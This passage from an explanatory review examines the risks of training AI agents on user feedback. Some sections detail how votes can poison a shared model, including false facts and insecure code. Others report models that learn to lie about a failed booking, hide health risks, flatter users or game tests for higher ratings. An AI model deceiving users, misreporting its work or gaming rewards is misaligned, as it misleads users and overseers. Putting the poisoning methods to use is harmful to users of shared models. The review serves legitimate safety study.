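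*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested a milder form of approval with newer models. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and were then trained on the versions that a simulated audience preferred. The audience saw only the messages, so it could not check them against the facts. Rates of misrepresentation, disinformation and other harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

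Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Qwen misrepresented products in 0.9 per cent of pitches before training and 1.4 per cent afterwards. Its largest relative increase was in social media disinformation, which rose from 1.7 to 4.0 per cent, and to 4.8 per cent when training also included predicting the audience's written comments. Llama's rate on the same measure fell from 7.8 to 6.6 per cent, and to 5.5 per cent with the comments. Learning from people's reasons as well as their choices therefore did not consistently protect against disinformation.

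El and Zou's models wrote the same text for the whole audience, so their experiment doesn't test targeting. Sharma and colleagues' data suggest that the conditions for targeting exist, because real conversations contain signs of vulnerability and users often approve of harmful conversations. But the data don't show that training on votes caused any of the harm.

### Steering a shared model

Some users may try to change how a model answers everyone else. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who could only write prompts and vote on the answers. The attacker asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gave a thumbs up when it chose the false one.

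An attacker can only reward answers that the model gives, and random choice means that it sometimes gives unlikely ones. In the one-weight model used earlier to explain COACH, approving an action that has probability p raises its weight by α(1 − p). Since the action occurs with probability p, each attempt raises the weight by an average of α · p(1 − p). This is about 0.01α for a false answer with a probability of 1 per cent, and 0.25α if the probability is 50 per cent.

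Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. They then asked it ordinary questions without the instruction to choose at random. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer.

| What the attacker taught | Multiple choice, before (%) | Multiple choice, after (%) | Open questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal is real | 5 | 65 | No effect |
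| False financial news | 34 | 81 | No effect |
| Code that skips a security check | not reported | 53 | 60% |

The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73 per cent of the time. Answers to open questions were much harder to influence, and only 16 per cent contained the false content even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples came from the attacker. The effect was also much smaller with direct preference optimisation. Reinforcing a bad habit that the model already partly has seems easier than teaching it a new fact, so insecure code is the more worrying result for coding agents.

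Other research gives widely varying estimates of how much data an attacker must poison. *SAFER* (2025) cites experiments in which poisoning 0.5 per cent of the preference data was enough to plant a hidden trigger, and others that needed to flip only 0.3 per cent of the labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis suggesting that an attacker may have to add a large set of examples. The attackers in the experiments with low figures had more control over the training data than an ordinary user has.

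Systems that learn from replies could be easier to attack than systems that learn from votes. OpenClaw-RL updates its weights after 16 turns, so one busy user of a shared assistant could supply a whole batch. An attacker could also write a correction that asks for particular words, without waiting for the model to produce them. Hillel and colleagues tested only votes, so their results don't show how much replies would help an attacker. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish benign from adversarial feedback.

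Honest feedback can steer a model too, if someone chooses who gives it. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, used truthful safety judgements from 104 people, each of whom judged three chatbot answers. They changed only which people judged which answers, based on how each person had judged similar answers before. This raised the share of new answers that the trained model flagged as unsafe from 16 to 72 per cent in one version of the experiment, but only from 0 to 5 per cent in another. A developer who decides which users' conversations to train on has a similar influence, and may use it unintentionally.

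### Making the result look good

A user can react only to what the agent shows them. In the invoicing example, the agent reported truthfully that the tests had failed, and OpenClaw-RL counted the user's complaint against that report. If the agent had claimed that everything worked, the user would probably have thanked it, and the false claim would have received +1. Even if the agent doesn't plan to deceive anyone, some of its random variations in wording may make failures less visible and get better reactions, and training then makes that wording more common.

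Williams and colleagues observed this in a setting where a model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to discourage the user from travelling, or to continue as if it hadn't tried to book. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the lies stopped, but the model tried more often to talk users out of their trips.

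The agent can also affect later ratings by changing the user's mood. In another setting, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but it shows why rewarding an agent for later replies can be worse than rewarding it only for the next one.

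In two milder examples of this, Cursor's agent asked questions to avoid risky edits, and some agents trained with ECHO learned to produce output that was easy to predict.

### What the weights can reveal

A model trained on people's conversations may reproduce parts of them. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) trained models on about 5,000 questions and answers, then repeatedly asked them for questions on various topics. One 14-billion-parameter model reproduced 2.4 per cent of the training questions almost word for word. When an attacker had added 50 examples that taught the model to answer such requests, the figure rose to 8.8 per cent. The questions came from public datasets, so the experiment did not measure the exposure of personal details.

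Furukawa and Oprea's models trained on the contributors' own words. Training with scores or self-distillation instead adjusts the probabilities of words the agent wrote, which should make copying less likely. But an agent's answer may repeat a client's name or a line from a contract, and if the user says thank you, training makes that answer more probable. A self-teacher that has read the user's next message may also favour details from it. An agent that learns to predict users' replies would train on their words directly, as those models did.

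### Which safeguards work?

Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data is the best-tested safeguard. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini do this, using four versions of the filter. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently best, and the trained model could still learn bad behaviour from borderline examples that passed the filter. They also mixed in ordinary safety data. Even at 75 per cent of the training examples, this did little to stop the harmful therapy advice, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests.

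Filters did worse against deliberate attacks. The best one that Furukawa and Oprea tried missed most of the poisoned examples. Its F1 score was 0.378, where 1 means finding every poisoned example without flagging any others. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) likewise reports that existing defences offer limited protection against annotators who give false labels. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) instead presents a framework for certifying how well training resists an attacker who adapts as training proceeds, and applies it to a simple reward model. In a video-rating task, Liu, Guo and Conitzer found that setting some judging assignments by a rule that ignores past judgements reduced the steering.

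Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the self-teacher's prompt, but haven't tested this. If a user insists that `parse_date` exists when it doesn't, a self-teacher that sees only this message might favour an answer that agrees with the user. If its prompt also included a rule to check factual claims, it might favour opening the file. Naveed and Fain's results show that such instructions can make a model much more accurate under pressure. But El and Zou's models became less truthful despite being told to stay truthful. Those instructions were in the agent's own prompt, so they didn't affect which answers training rewarded. A principle in the self-teacher's prompt would affect which answers are rewarded.

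Separate weights for each user would stop one person's feedback from changing anyone else's model and keep private details out of a shared one. But they could make flattery and manipulation worse, as Williams and colleagues expect, because each model would adapt to one person's weaknesses. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personal models but warns that they could tailor persuasion to an individual's biases and emotional vulnerabilities.

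Storing notes about the user instead of changing the weights doesn't avoid the problem. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a user's profile just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. But a user can read and delete a note. Weights personalized to a user can also change back, as Kleine Buening and colleagues found when a simulated user reversed a style preference. That only happens if the user starts asking for something different, which someone who enjoys flattery won't do.

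Testing a model before each update can help if the tests measure something other than user approval. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behavioural problems even when users liked the new model. It also plans to give more weight to its expert testers. Williams and colleagues' results suggest testing on conversations like those used in training, because general benchmarks missed the targeted behaviour. Even in such conversations, language models acting as judges recognised blatant harm more reliably than subtle steering.

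Studies with people can measure manipulation more directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. Such studies are too slow to run before every update of systems that change as often as Cursor's agent or OpenClaw-RL, so developers would have to update less often or rely on automated tests between studies.

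The remaining option is to tie users' reactions to outcomes that a program can check. OpenClaw-RL does this in long tasks, where the judge's votes can't overturn the test result. Wang and colleagues tested whether this improves performance, but not whether it prevents manipulation. In OpenAI's account, the main reward had restrained sycophancy until other changes weakened that reward, which gives this option some indirect support.

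Conversations often contain facts that a program could check. In the booking example, the tool's error message, which the user never saw, shows that the agent's claim was false. A trainer could give any such claim −1 regardless of how the user reacted. This would remove the reward for lying about the booking. It wouldn't stop the agent from talking the user out of the trip, and it wouldn't help with the therapy chatbot, because its advice can't be checked against a log.

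### Are conventional rewards any safer?

Conventional rewards also encourage agents to exploit whatever the rewards don't measure, as when a coding agent writes code to recognise the test cases. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues in which models trained on deliberately flawed rewards then exploited flaws in other tasks. They also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and programming questions.

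A model can still learn to flatter users when another model judges its replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately 3.0 percentage points more often than when the instructions played these values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random moved the results in both directions.

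Conventional rewards, such as annotator ratings and tests, do have some advantages over user feedback. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn tricks that work on annotators in general but can't adapt to one person. When developers find a flaw in a test, they can fix it for every future attempt, but they can't fix a user's liking for agreement. Ordinary users also can't poison a test suite they can't edit.

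But if the invoicing agent passes every test and also deletes a folder that no test covers, it still gets a score of 1. If the agent's report mentions the folder, the user's complaint may be the only sign that anything went wrong.
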